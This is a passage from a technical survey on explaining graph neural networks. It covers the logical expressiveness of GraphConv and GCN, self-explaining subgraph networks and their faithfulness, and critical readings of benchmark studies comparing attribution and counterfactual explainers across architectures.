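The weights are

$$W_1 = \begin{pmatrix}1&0&0&1\\0&1&0&0\\0&0&0&1\\0&0&0&0\end{pmatrix},\quad
W_2 = \begin{pmatrix}0&0&0&0\\0&0&1&0\\0&0&0&0\\0&0&0&0\end{pmatrix},\quad
b = (0,\,0,\,-1,\,-1).$$

The first two columns copy the atom type. The third counts the oxygen neighbours and subtracts 1, so the result is at least 1 exactly when there are two or more. The fourth adds entries 1 and 3 and subtracts 1, which gives 1 only if both are 1. The vectors for a nitro group attached to a benzene ring change as follows.

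| | Start | After layer 1 | After layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nitrogen | (1, 0, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 1, 0) | (1, 0, 1, 1) |
| Each oxygen | (0, 1, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 0, 0) |
| Each carbon | (0, 0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0, 0) |

Further layers with the same weights change nothing. For "not $\varphi$", the construction uses a weight of $-1$ and a bias of 1. A network with ordinary ReLU can compute the same function, because truncated ReLU equals $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x-1)$ and the next layer's weights can take the difference. These weights work on graphs of every size, whereas those in Theorem 2 depend on the given graph.

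The "only if" direction rests on a theorem by Martin Otto. If a first-order property cannot be expressed in graded modal logic, there are two nodes with identical computation trees of every height, but only one of the nodes has the property. By Theorem 1, a message-passing network gives both nodes the same output, so it misclassifies one of them.

First-order logic can express "lies on a six-membered ring" by asserting that six different nodes form a cycle, but GraphConv cannot express it, because a node of a triangle has the same computation trees as a node of the ring. No GraphConv network can therefore implement the rule "nitro group on a six-membered ring" on all graphs. It can only approximate the ring condition with a condition on neighbours, neighbours of neighbours and so on, which may hold for exactly the nodes on such rings in the molecules of a particular dataset.

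The negative half of Theorem 8 also holds for GCN, because by Theorem 3 GCN gives identical vectors to nodes whose computation trees are identical at every height. The positive half fails for plain GCN, which cannot even decide whether an atom is a carbon, because it gives the two atoms of carbon monoxide the same vector.

Graded modal logic also cannot refer to nodes elsewhere in the graph. Barceló and colleagues trained networks to find red nodes in graphs that contain at least one blue node. About 20% of the nodes were positive, so answering "no" for every node would be roughly 80% accurate. On line-shaped graphs, ordinary message passing with seven layers reached 89% accuracy. A single layer reached 100% when each node also received the sum of all node vectors in the graph.

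### What the theorem allows rule extractors to claim

If a trained node classifier computes a first-order property, Theorem 8 guarantees an exact formula for it in graded modal logic, but training does not ensure that the property is first-order. A single GraphConv unit that adds 1 for every red neighbour and subtracts 1 for every blue one is positive exactly when a node has more red neighbours than blue. *How Expressive Are Graph Neural Networks in the Presence of Node Identifiers?* (2026) gives this as an example of a property that first-order logic cannot express. *The Logic of Graph Neural Networks* (2021) gives another example, "twice as many neighbours of one kind as of another", which graded modal logic cannot express. Both properties need only simple weights, so there is no reason to think that training avoids them.

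A limit on node degrees removes this obstacle in principle. If no node has more than four neighbours, "more red neighbours than blue" is equivalent to a list of four cases: at least one red and no blue, at least two red and at most one blue, and so on. More generally, with finitely many node features and bounded degrees, there are finitely many computation trees of height $L$. Graded modal logic can describe each one completely, so every $L$-layer GraphConv node classifier has an exact formula on such graphs.

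The formula may be far too long to read. With the 14 atom types of Mutagenicity and at most four neighbours per atom, there are up to $14\binom{18}{4} = 42{,}840$ trees of height 1 and up to about $2\times10^{18}$ of height 2. Chemistry rules out most of them, but a readable rule will usually have to be an approximation, so the explanation should include its error rate.

Restricted networks allow stronger guarantees. Kostylev describes networks that take the maximum over neighbours instead of the sum, have no negative entries in their weight matrices, and use an unbounded increasing activation with no negative outputs. In these networks, adding nodes, edges or labels to the input never turns a "yes" into a "no". To test the rule "every node with a neighbour that has an oxygen neighbour gets a yes", one runs the network on the smallest example, a path of three nodes with an oxygen at one end.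 If the node at the other end gets a "yes", the rule holds in every graph.

Such a network is equivalent to a finite list of tree-shaped patterns joined by "or". It cannot count, so it cannot express "at least two oxygens". With a plain sum, as in GraphConv, the same restriction to non-negative weights still guarantees a finite list of patterns, but the patterns may now require two neighbours to be different nodes. Ordinary training also produces negative weights, so one has to impose the restriction from the start, and the network then cannot learn rules that depend on something being absent.

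In *Logical Distillation of Graph Neural Networks*, Pluska, Welke and colleagues (2024) train a decision tree to approximate the network. Its branches test formulas in an extension of C2, the first-order logic with two variables and counting. C2 contains graded modal logic and can also refer to distant nodes. Pluska and colleagues report that the tree is about as accurate as the network, and more accurate when C2 can express the true rule. The higher accuracy helps prediction, but where the tree is right and the network is wrong, the tree does not describe the network.

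Logical rules can reveal things that no highlighted subgraph would. In *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs*, Azzolin, Malhotra and colleagues (2025) matched a finding of Pluska and colleagues that a network can score perfectly on AIDS, a benchmark of molecules, with a simple rule on the number of nodes. They add that the distilled rules are readable only for simple datasets.

### Networks that return a subgraph with each prediction

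All the methods above explain a network after training. A self-explaining network produces its explanation as part of the prediction. It has two modules: an extractor $q$ scores the edges of the input $G$ and selects a subgraph, and a classifier $f$ sees only that subgraph, so the prediction is

$$g(G) = f(q(G)).$$

Training rewards correct predictions and penalises large subgraphs. Azzolin and colleagues prove that, under idealised conditions, the loss is lowest exactly when $q$ returns a smallest subgraph that receives the same label as $G$. They call this a trivial explanation and compare it with a prime implicant, a standard notion from formal logic. A subgraph $R$ of $G$ is a prime implicant if

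$$g(R') = g(G) \quad\text{for every } R' \text{ with } R\subseteq R'\subseteq G,$$

and no smaller subgraph inside $R$ has this property. A prime implicant thus fixes the label whatever else from $G$ one adds back, whereas a trivial explanation only has to receive the right label on its own.

The difference shows up on a triangle with two simple classifiers.

| Classifier | Trivial explanation | Prime implicant |
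|---|---|---|
| "The graph has an edge" | one edge | one edge |
| "No node is isolated" | one edge | two edges |

An edge by itself has no isolated node, so it is a trivial explanation for the second classifier. But adding the triangle's third node without its edges creates an isolated node and changes the label. Two of the triangle's edges touch all three nodes, so none can be isolated. Azzolin and colleagues prove that the two classifiers have the same trivial explanations on every graph where they agree, so a user could collect these explanations for an entire dataset and still not know which classifier produced them.

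The second classifier outputs "no" on a graph with an isolated node, and a user would expect the explanation to be that node. However, any other node is an equally good trivial explanation, because every node becomes isolated when separated from the rest of the graph.

Azzolin and colleagues prove that trivial explanations are also prime implicants when the label depends on whether a motif is present. They state this for all properties of the form "there are nodes such that ...", but the proof only works if adding edges cannot destroy the match. For example, take the property "there are two nodes without an edge between them" on a three-node path. Two neighbouring nodes without their edge form a trivial explanation, but restoring the edge changes the label, so the explanation is not a prime implicant.

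Prime implicants are hard to check in practice, because checking one means running the network on every subgraph between $R$ and $G$. For a molecule with 31 bonds and an explanation of five, there are $2^{26}$ sets of bonds to check, or about 67 million. Prime implicants can also be large. For "no node is isolated", a prime implicant has to reach every node, so it grows with the graph.

Minimal explanations of either kind can also fail a common test of necessity, which checks whether damaging the explanation changes the prediction. If a classifier detects nitro groups and a molecule has two, either group alone is a complete and minimal reason for the prediction, but removing it doesn't change the prediction because the other remains. Azzolin and colleagues prove that an explanation has non-zero necessity only if it overlaps every prime implicant. A low score may therefore reflect redundancy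 in the molecule rather than a mistake by the explainer.

Some rules, such as "more red nodes than blue", cannot be expressed naturally as a subgraph. To handle them, Azzolin and colleagues add a second channel to the network, a linear model on the summed node features. On random graphs labelled by this rule, the combined network relied on the linear channel and reached 100% accuracy, which dropped to 50% when that channel was switched off. It also stayed at 100% on two test sets that differed from the training data, where GIN fell to 94% and 87%. On a motif task, the combined network used only the subgraph channel. The linear channel does not always help with new data, however. On one shifted version of the motif task, the combined network's accuracy was 49%, compared with 57% for the same network without the linear channel.

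### Explanations that score well without explaining

The selected subgraph need not contain the reason for the prediction, even though it is all that $f$ sees. *GNN Explanations that do not Explain and How to find Them* (2026), also by Azzolin and colleagues, shows that many self-explaining networks can achieve the best possible loss with explanations unrelated to how they infer the label.

The extractor receives the whole molecule, so it can infer the label. Suppose, for example, that it returns a single carbon atom for every mutagenic molecule and a single hydrogen atom for every other one. The classifier then predicts every label correctly from that atom alone, and the explanations are as small as possible. But carbon is not what makes a molecule mutagenic, and nearly every molecule in the data contains both atoms. The theorem on trivial explanations does not exclude this case, because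 it assumes that $f$ on its own gives the true label for every graph.

The same paper finds that most faithfulness metrics can miss such explanations. An attacker can plant them to hide that a network uses a sensitive attribute, and they also arise in normal training. Azzolin, Teso and colleagues propose a new metric that marks them as unfaithful in both situations. *Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable, and Domain Invariant GNNs* (Azzolin, Longa and colleagues, 2025) shows that even in less extreme cases, an explanation can be faithful by one metric and unfaithful by another.

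Another possible check is to feed the explanation back into the network and see whether it returns the same explanation. *Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It* (2026) reports that existing self-explaining networks often fail this test, mainly because the scores of unimportant edges change, while important edges stay fairly stable, so a failure may not be a serious problem. Passing the test doesn't guarantee a useful explanation either, because an extractor whose explanation is a single carbon atom passes if it returns that atom when given it.

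### Why users may still want subgraphs

The main argument for subgraphs is that people can read them. Chemists reason in functional groups and can relate a drawing of a nitro group directly to what they know about toxicity. For this reason, Armgaan and colleagues convert the trees their method uses internally into subgraphs at the end. They describe a dilemma between readability and faithfulness to what the network computes. Azzolin and colleagues also defend subgraphs for tasks where the label depends on a motif.

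Many motifs contain rings, and message passing cannot decide in general whether a graph contains a triangle. When a label depends on such a motif, a subgraph may correctly explain the label but misdescribe how the network predicts it. A nitro group is a safer case because it is a small tree, which graded modal logic can describe.

One reply is to change the network so that it operates on subgraphs. The network in *Everybody Needs a Little HELP* (Jürß, Magister and colleagues, 2023) runs a few message-passing layers, groups nodes with similar vectors, and merges each connected piece of a group into a single node. It then repeats the process on the smaller graph. For molecules, users can inspect which atoms the network merged at each stage. The method can separate some graphs that 1-WL cannot, such as a six-node ring and a pair of triangles. All nodes in both graphs have the same vector, so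 the ring merges into one node and the triangles into two, and a sum readout can then distinguish them.

Even here, a drawing can suggest more than the network used. A merged node gets the average of its members' vectors. If all nodes have the same features, a single triangle and a single six-node ring each become one node with the same vector, so the network cannot tell them apart after the merge. A highlighted ring would therefore mean only that its nodes form one connected piece.

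An explainer for an ordinary GraphConv network can still highlight a six-membered ring. Next to it, the explainer could show a triangle and an eight-membered ring with the same computation trees, or state the condition in words, such as "a carbon with two carbon neighbours, each of which has two carbon neighbours". A chemist can read either version, and neither implies that the network detected the size of the ring.

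## Explainers tested on GraphConv, GCN and ChebNet

Two experimental studies include trained GraphConv, GCN and ChebNet models. One compares attribution methods and the other counterfactual explainers. Both find differences between the architectures, but the networks also differed in depth, width and training. In the counterfactual study, the ChebNet models probably ignored the edges.

### Twelve explainers on eight architectures

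In *Explaining the Explainers in Graph Neural Networks*, Longa, Azzolin and colleagues (2024) ran twelve explainers on eight architectures and six datasets. Six of the architectures are GraphConv, GCN, ChebNet, GIN, GraphSAGE with an average over neighbours, and GAT, which uses attention. The other two, Set2Set and MinCutPool, use GCN layers but combine the node vectors in a more elaborate way. ChebNet had $K=5$, so a single layer reached at least four steps.

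Six of the explainers use gradients. The others include GNNExplainer; SubgraphX, which searches for a connected subgraph with a high Shapley value; and RG-Explainer, which builds a subgraph step by step through reinforcement learning.

Four datasets are graph classification tasks, in which one or more motifs are attached to a random graph:

- Grid asks whether the graph contains a 3 × 3 grid.
- Grid-House asks whether it contains both a grid and a house, or only one of them.
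- Stars asks whether it contains one star, two stars, or three or four.
- House-Color asks whether the one house with a uniform colour is blue or green.

The two node classification datasets are BA-Shapes, where the label is a node's position in a house-shaped motif, and Infection, where the label depends on a node's distance from an infected node. GraphConv was tested only on graph classification.

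The study scores each explanation in two ways. Plausibility compares it with the planted motif. It is the probability that a randomly chosen motif node scores higher than a randomly chosen node outside the motif, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Fidelity compares the explanation with the network's behaviour. Let $S$ be the average drop in the predicted class's probability when the network sees only the explanation, and $C$ the average drop when it sees only the rest of the graph. A good explanation has a small $S$ and a large $C$, and the fidelity score is

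$$F = \frac{2\,(1-S)\,C}{(1-S)+C}.$$

With $S=0.1$ and $C=0.7$, for example, $F$ is 0.79.

Longa and colleagues ranked every pair of architecture and explainer on each dataset, using only the class that the pair explained best, then averaged the ranks. The table shows which architecture had the best single explanation, which was easiest to explain on average across explainers, and which was hardest.

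| | Overall | Grid | Grid-House | Stars | House-Color |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best, plausibility | GraphConv | GraphConv | ChebNet | Set2Set | GCN |
| Best, fidelity | GraphConv | GraphConv | Set2Set | GraphConv | Set2Set |
| Easiest, plausibility | GCN | GCN | GCN | Set2Set | MinCutPool |
| Easiest, fidelity | GCN | GCN | GCN | GraphConv | GCN |
| Hardest, plausibility | GIN | GIN | GIN | MinCutPool | GIN |
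| Hardest, fidelity | GIN | GIN | GIN | MinCutPool | GIN |

Both of GraphConv's overall wins came with gradient methods that score edges. On Grid, its plausibility was best with RG-Explainer and its fidelity was best with SubgraphX. SubgraphX gave the grid's edges high scores that varied a lot from graph to graph, while RG-Explainer gave them lower but more consistent scores.

The proposed reasons for these rankings are tentative. GCN is a simple architecture, but so are GraphSAGE and GIN, and Longa and colleagues say they can't identify what else might explain such a large difference. They were puzzled that GIN was difficult to explain, because their version uses a single-layer MLP and so is no more non-linear than GCN. They suggest that researchers have developed and tested most explainers on GCN, which may favour it.

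In node classification, GIN had the best fidelity, both with its best explainer and on average, and ChebNet was the hardest to explain by both measures. An architecture that is hard to explain in one task can therefore be easy to explain in another, so the rankings are harder to attribute to the layers themselves.

### Depth, readout and missing information

The networks in this comparison differ in size and length of training as well as layer type. For each dataset and architecture, Longa and colleagues looked for the simplest network that reached 95% training accuracy, so they used more layers for architectures that were harder to fit to a dataset. The table gives the number of message-passing layers, their width and the number of training epochs.

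| Dataset | GCN | GraphConv | ChebNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | 3 × 30, 1,500 epochs | 2 × 30, 500 epochs | 2 × 30, 1,000 epochs |
| Grid-House | 4 × 60, 7,000 epochs | 2 × 30, 500 epochs | 3 × 30, 1,000 epochs |
| Stars | 3 × 70, 1,000 epochs | 2 × 30, 500 epochs | 2 × 30, 1,000 epochs |
| House-Color | 2 × 30, 4,000 epochs | 2 × 30, 500 epochs | 2 × 30, 500 epochs |

Accuracy is unlikely to explain the differences between the three architectures, because all twelve networks had a test accuracy of at least 97%. The distance over which each network combines information is a more serious confounder. On Grid, a node's final vector depends on nodes up to two steps away in GraphConv, three in GCN and at least eight in ChebNet. Since the graphs have only 15 to 30 nodes, ChebNet's final vectors may depend on nearly the whole graph.

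Longa and colleagues conclude that the readout alone can also change how explainable a network is. Set2Set, which uses the same layers as GCN but a learned readout instead of a simple one, was harder to explain overall. Their comparison isolates the readout best on Grid, where both networks had the same layers and trained for the same number of epochs. On Grid-House, GCN trained for 7,000 epochs and Set2Set for 1,500.

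Limited distinguishing power kept GraphSAGE and GAT from reaching 95% training accuracy on Grid, Grid-House and Stars, the three graph datasets without node features, but both reached 99% test accuracy on House-Color. If all nodes start with the same vector, a plain or attention-weighted average over neighbours returns that vector. All nodes therefore still share the same vector after every layer, and the readout can depend only on the number of nodes. GCN avoids this on irregular graphs because its coefficients don't sum to 1 at every node.

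This account does not explain why GraphSAGE classified BA-Shapes perfectly, since that dataset usually has no informative features either. Its nodes must have carried some information in this study, or the layer did not use a plain average.

Infection may show another effect of distinguishing power. Its graph is directed, and 50 of its 1,000 nodes are infected. Infected nodes have label 0, nodes that an infected node can reach in one or two steps have label 1, and all others have label 2. GCN and GIN use the same weights for a node and its neighbours, which can obscure whether the node or a neighbour is infected.

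Two layers of GCN, or of GIN with $\epsilon=0$, can give the same vector to nodes with different labels. This happens in two chains where each node has one incoming edge. In the first chain only the last node is infected, so its label is 0. In the second only the node two steps before the last is infected, so the last node's label is 1. The first layer adds each node's features to those of its predecessor. In both chains, one of the last two nodes then has the sum "infected plus healthy" and the other has "healthy plus healthy". The second layer adds these two sums, so the last node gets the same vector in both chains.

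The study's two-layer GCN and GIN both had a test accuracy of 95.0%, the same figure they would get by mislabelling exactly the infected nodes. GraphSAGE, which has separate weights for a node and its neighbours, reached 99.5%. The match could be a coincidence, and ChebNet also has separate weights but scored 95.0% on test nodes after 99.3% in training. But if GCN and GIN did mislabel the infected nodes, the study's results for them leave those nodes out, because the study explains only correct predictions.

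### When the planted motif is the wrong answer

Plausibility assumes that an accurate network uses the planted motif. *When Comparing to Ground Truth Is Wrong* (Faber et al., 2021) warned against this assumption and recommended controlled benchmarks in which the evidence for each label is known. Longa and colleagues designed their datasets with this advice in mind, but a network can still solve some of them without the motif.

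On Grid, as on BA-2Motifs, counting edges may be enough to separate the classes. Longa and colleagues note that the random part contains no squares, which suggests that it is a tree. A tree with $n$ nodes has $n-1$ edges, so the average degree in a graph without a grid is $2-2/n$. A 3 × 3 grid has 9 nodes and 12 edges. If one edge attaches it to a tree and the whole graph has $n$ nodes, the graph has $n+3$ edges and an average degree of $2+6/n$. A GraphConv layer with an average readout can compute the average degree, and a threshold of 2 separates the classes perfectly. For such a network, an explainer that highlighted the grid would have perfect plausibility but would be wrong about how the network classifies graphs.

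The GraphConv network trained on Grid could not have recognised a square with only two layers, though it may have used something more local. Without node features, a two-layer GraphConv vector depends only on a node's degree and the degrees of its neighbours. The grid's centre has four neighbours of degree 3, and so does the centre of a 13-node tree in which each of the four neighbours also has two leaves. The network gives both centres the same vector, so the high plausibility of its explanations can mean at most that it responds to degrees typical of a grid.

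Longa and colleagues tested this directly on Stars by giving every trained network graphs that contained only the supposed evidence, one to four separate stars with no random graph. All the networks predicted "three or four stars" every time. One or two stars alone are therefore not sufficient for the correct prediction.

The way the dataset was built suggests a reason. The total number of nodes has the same distribution in every class, so graphs with more stars have smaller random parts. A network that relies on the size of the random part would treat a graph without one as an extreme case of the class with the most stars. But the published sizes can't all be right, because four 16-node stars would have 64 nodes, more than the stated maximum of 50.

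Explainers that identify the stars can still score the nodes within them differently. For GIN on graphs with two stars, one method always gave the centres the highest scores, while integrated gradients gave them low scores. Both methods had nearly the same plausibility and fidelity, so neither measure can be used to choose between them.

Some classes have no distinguishing motif. A network can solve Grid-House by detecting graphs with both motifs and treating "only one" as the default, which Longa and colleagues call laziness. Plausible explanations also tended to be faithful for graphs with both motifs, but for graphs with only one, high plausibility usually came with low fidelity, and low plausibility with high fidelity. On House-Color, each pair of architecture and explainer did well on only one of the two colours, although the classes differ only in colour. The overall rankings don't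 show this difference because they use only each pair's better class.

A fairer benchmark would choose evidence that message passing can distinguish. For a network with $L$ layers, one could mark the nodes whose colours after $L$ rounds of 1-WL occur in only one class. On featureless graphs with $L=1$, these are the nodes whose degrees occur in only one class. Fontanesi and colleagues (2025) build a benchmark's ground truth from 1-WL colours. A sufficiently expressive network can then detect the evidence, but a trained network may still rely on something else, such as the average degree.

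Infection already meets the condition, because GraphConv can compute from a node's computation tree whether the node is infected or reachable in one or two steps from an infected node. For label 1, any path of one or two steps from an infected node is a valid explanation, and the study scores an explainer against the path it matches best. For label 2, the explanation must include every path of up to two steps that leads to the node, since the network has to rule out an infected node on all of them.

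### Changing features as well as edges

The second study is *COMBINEX*, in which Giorgi and colleagues compare their counterfactual explainer with six others on GCN, GraphConv and ChebNet. Their method minimises

$$\mathcal L = \mathcal L_{CF} + (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal L_E + \alpha\,\mathcal L_X.$$

The first term pushes the prediction towards a different class and disappears once the class has changed. The other two penalise changes to edges and to features. The weight $\alpha$ sets the balance between them and can vary during the search.

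The table gives validity on CiteSeer, a network of 3,312 scientific papers whose features record the words each paper contains. Random Edges and Random Features make random changes. EGO cuts out a subgraph around the node, UNR looks for subgraphs whose removal changes a node's nearest neighbours in the vector space, and CFF combines factual and counterfactual objectives.

| Explainer | GCN | GraphConv | ChebNet |
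|---|---|---|---|
| COMBINEX | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Random Features | 0.514 | 0.481 | 0.675 |
| Random Edges | 0.123 | 0.076 | 0.000 |
| CF-GNNExplainer | 0.108 | 0.071 | 0.000 |
| UNR | 0.047 | 0.017 | 0.000 |
| EGO | 0.012 | 0.005 | 0.000 |
| CFF | 0.010 | 0.165 | 0.210 |

Giorgi and colleagues attribute COMBINEX's success to its balance between edge and feature changes. On CiteSeer, though, its success seems to come entirely from feature changes. To three decimal places, the share of edges that COMBINEX changed was zero for all three architectures. A variant that can change only features also had perfect validity on GCN. It altered about 0.1% of the feature values, compared with 3.1% for the standard version, and its counterfactuals were closer to the original data.

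The comparison with CF-GNNExplainer is therefore mainly between changing words and deleting citations. Deleting citations rarely changed a prediction, even when many were deleted at random. On GCN, Random Edges removed 39% of the edges in its successful cases and had slightly higher validity than CF-GNNExplainer, which removed 7%.

The difference between GCN and GraphConv is small and inconsistent. Random deletions changed more predictions in GCN on four of the five node datasets in the next table, but on Karate they changed twice as many in GraphConv. In graph classification, they succeeded on 82% of the Proteins graphs with GCN and 21% with GraphConv, but on 60% and 85% of the Enzymes graphs. The GCN models had 128 numbers per node, twice as many as the GraphConv models, so even a consistent difference would not isolate the effect of normalisation.

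### Whether the ChebNet models used the graph

The zeros for ChebNet may have occurred because the models had $K=1$. By the paper's formula, such a network ignores the edges, so no change to the citations could affect a prediction.

This is an inference, because the paper also calls $K$ the "filter order", which could mean the degree of the polynomial. In that case, the models did use the graph. However, the paper uses PyTorch Geometric's names for its layers (ChebConv, GCNConv and GraphConv), and in that library $K$ is the number of terms in the polynomial. Giorgi and colleagues submitted the paper in February 2025, and its listing shows no revision that changes the setting.

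The other node classification results support the inference. The table gives the validity of Random Edges on five datasets.

| Dataset | GCN | GraphConv | ChebNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karate | 0.321 | 0.643 | 0.000 |
| Actor | 0.728 | 0.488 | 0.000 |
| PubMed | 0.293 | 0.097 | 0.000 |
| Cora | 0.240 | 0.210 | 0.000 |
| CiteSeer | 0.123 | 0.076 | 0.000 |

If a network used information from neighbouring nodes, removing many edges at random would probably change at least a few of its predictions. CF-GNNExplainer, EGO and UNR also scored exactly zero on all five datasets with ChebNet. These scores could mean that ChebNet ignored neighbouring nodes, but a software fault that kept the edited edges from reaching the ChebNet layer would produce the same zeros. Checking the released code would show which explanation is right.

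CFF had some success with ChebNet on all five datasets, which seems to contradict this reading. But CFF may have changed something other than the edges in these experiments. On Cora and CiteSeer, it succeeded for 21% of the nodes with ChebNet and 1% with GCN, even though random edge deletions affected only GCN.

The graph classification results are harder to reconcile with $K=1$. If the network ignores edges, deleting them should never change its prediction. Yet Random Edges and CF-GNNExplainer had non-zero validity on all four datasets.

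| Dataset | Random Edges: validity | Edges changed | CF-GNNExplainer: validity | Edges changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIDS | 0.240 | 23.7% | 0.241 | 17.8% |
| Proteins | 0.612 | 37.8% | 0.598 | 2.1% |
| Enzymes | 0.244 | 36.5% | 0.240 | 45.6% |
| COIL-DEL | 0.006 | 30.2% | 0.007 | 2.1% |

With ChebNet, the two methods have almost the same validity on each dataset, even where one changes eighteen times as many edges as the other. With GraphConv, their validity on Proteins differed much more, at 0.211 and 0.743. If the edits caused the changes in ChebNet's predictions, such different edits would be unlikely to succeed equally often. Something that both methods share may have caused the changes instead. EGO had zero validity on all four datasets with ChebNet, which is also consistent with a network that ignores edges.

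Suppose that fidelity counts a counterfactual as +1 if it turns a correct prediction into a wrong one and −1 if it does the reverse, as is common in this literature. AIDS has two classes and COMBINEX changed every prediction, so its fidelity of 0.513 is the share of correct predictions minus the share of wrong ones. The network must then have misclassified about 24% of the molecules. The edge methods succeeded on almost exactly the same share, and their fidelity of about −0.94 means that nearly all of these successes were on misclassified molecules.

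Such a match suggests a problem with how the evaluation handles misclassified graphs. On Proteins, the same calculation gives ChebNet an accuracy of about 24%, well below random guessing on a two-class task. The published tables also give different figures for the share of edges CF-GNNExplainer changed on AIDS, with 0% in the main text and 17.8% in the appendix.

ChebNet therefore probably used $K=1$ for node classification, and it is plausible but unconfirmed that it did for graph classification too. If so, the ChebNet results provide no evidence about Chebyshev filters. This would also explain why, on Actor, Cora and PubMed, all versions of COMBINEX that can change edges had identical validity with ChebNet, regardless of their schedule for $\alpha$.

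### Counterfactuals that add edges

CF-GNNExplainer can only delete edges. Two explainers from 2026 can also add them, but neither study tested GraphConv or ChebNet.

*Beyond Edge Deletion* (De Sanctis, De Sanctis et al., 2026) presents XPlore, which updates a full matrix of possible edges and can also change node features. The paper tests XPlore on GCN models. The table gives validity as a percentage and separates the effect of adding edges from that of changing features.

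| Dataset | Delete edges only | Add and delete edges | Also change features |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCR | 50.0 | 99.7 | 100.0 |
| BZR | 19.8 | 98.5 | 100.0 |
| MUTAG | 10.1 | 45.7 | 67.6 |
| BBBP | 22.3 | 38.9 | 79.8 |
| PROTEINS | 16.4 | 17.1 | 65.4 |
| AIDS | 0.1 | 0.3 | 30.3 |

The limits of deletion are clearest on TCR, whose classes are trees and graphs with cycles. Deleting edges can turn a graph with cycles into a tree but cannot create a cycle, so a deletion-only explainer should fail on the trees. Its validity was 50%. This low score comes from the allowed edits, not the network's architecture. On PROTEINS and AIDS, adding edges hardly helped, and nearly all of the improvement came from the features.

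XPlore's high validity may partly reflect very large edits. The search starts from the original adjacency matrix plus random noise with mean zero, and it counts an edge as present if its value is at least zero. As described, this would add about half of all missing edges at the start. A molecule with 25 atoms and 26 bonds has 274 unbonded pairs of atoms, so the first candidate would have about 137 extra bonds. Later steps can remove them, and the method keeps the closest counterfactual it finds. However, De Sanctis and colleagues acknowledge that its edits are generally large.

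They argue that the edited graphs still resemble the originals in meaning, as measured by the similarity of vectors from ten graph embedding methods. They concede that some counterfactuals still work because they are unlike the training data. The method also doesn't enforce chemical rules, so it may propose a molecule that can't exist.

*ATEX-CF* (Zhang, Khan and colleagues, 2026) sets a much tighter limit of five edits by default. Its explainer uses an adversarial attack to find candidate edges to add, and looks in the node's neighbourhood for candidate edges to delete. It then drops any edit the counterfactual doesn't need. A penalty discourages large changes in node degrees and in how many of a node's neighbours are connected to each other.

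In one example, a model approves a loan if the applicant has an income above 5 and more than three connections. It rejects an applicant with income 6 and three connections. Deleting connections can't reverse the decision, but adding one can. GraphConv can express this rule exactly because the rule only combines a property of the node with a count of its neighbours.

*ATEX-CF* had the best average rank of ten methods across six datasets and five measures, at 2.40, followed by CF-GNNExplainer at 4.67. A more informative experiment kept the network and the explainer fixed and varied only how much adding an edge counted toward the edit budget. On Cora with GCN and a total budget of 20, the method changed 70% of predictions when additions and deletions counted equally. When each addition counted as 21, which ruled additions out, it changed 42%. The average number of edits was 1.78 in both cases,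 so the extra successes came from the choice of edits rather than their number.

### Comparing the layers under equal conditions

Random variation also makes it hard to attribute differences to architecture. Longa and colleagues list one trained network for each combination of dataset and architecture, and their stability analysis compares different graphs, not repeated training runs. GNNExplainer's rankings also vary between runs on the same graph, so a single set of explanations may reflect the random seed as well as the architecture.

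Comparing GraphConv with ChebNet can isolate the effect of normalisation, because ChebNet with two terms and $\lambda_{\max}=2$ is GraphConv with degree normalisation. If both networks have the same depth, width, readout and training, a consistent difference in their explanation scores would point to normalisation. Adding terms to ChebNet would show the effect of a longer reach, and comparing the two-term version with GCN would show the effect of sharing weights between a node and its neighbours.

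The test would also have to define edge removal. For GCN and ChebNet, a study would need to report scores under both edge deletion and message suppression, because the two can differ.
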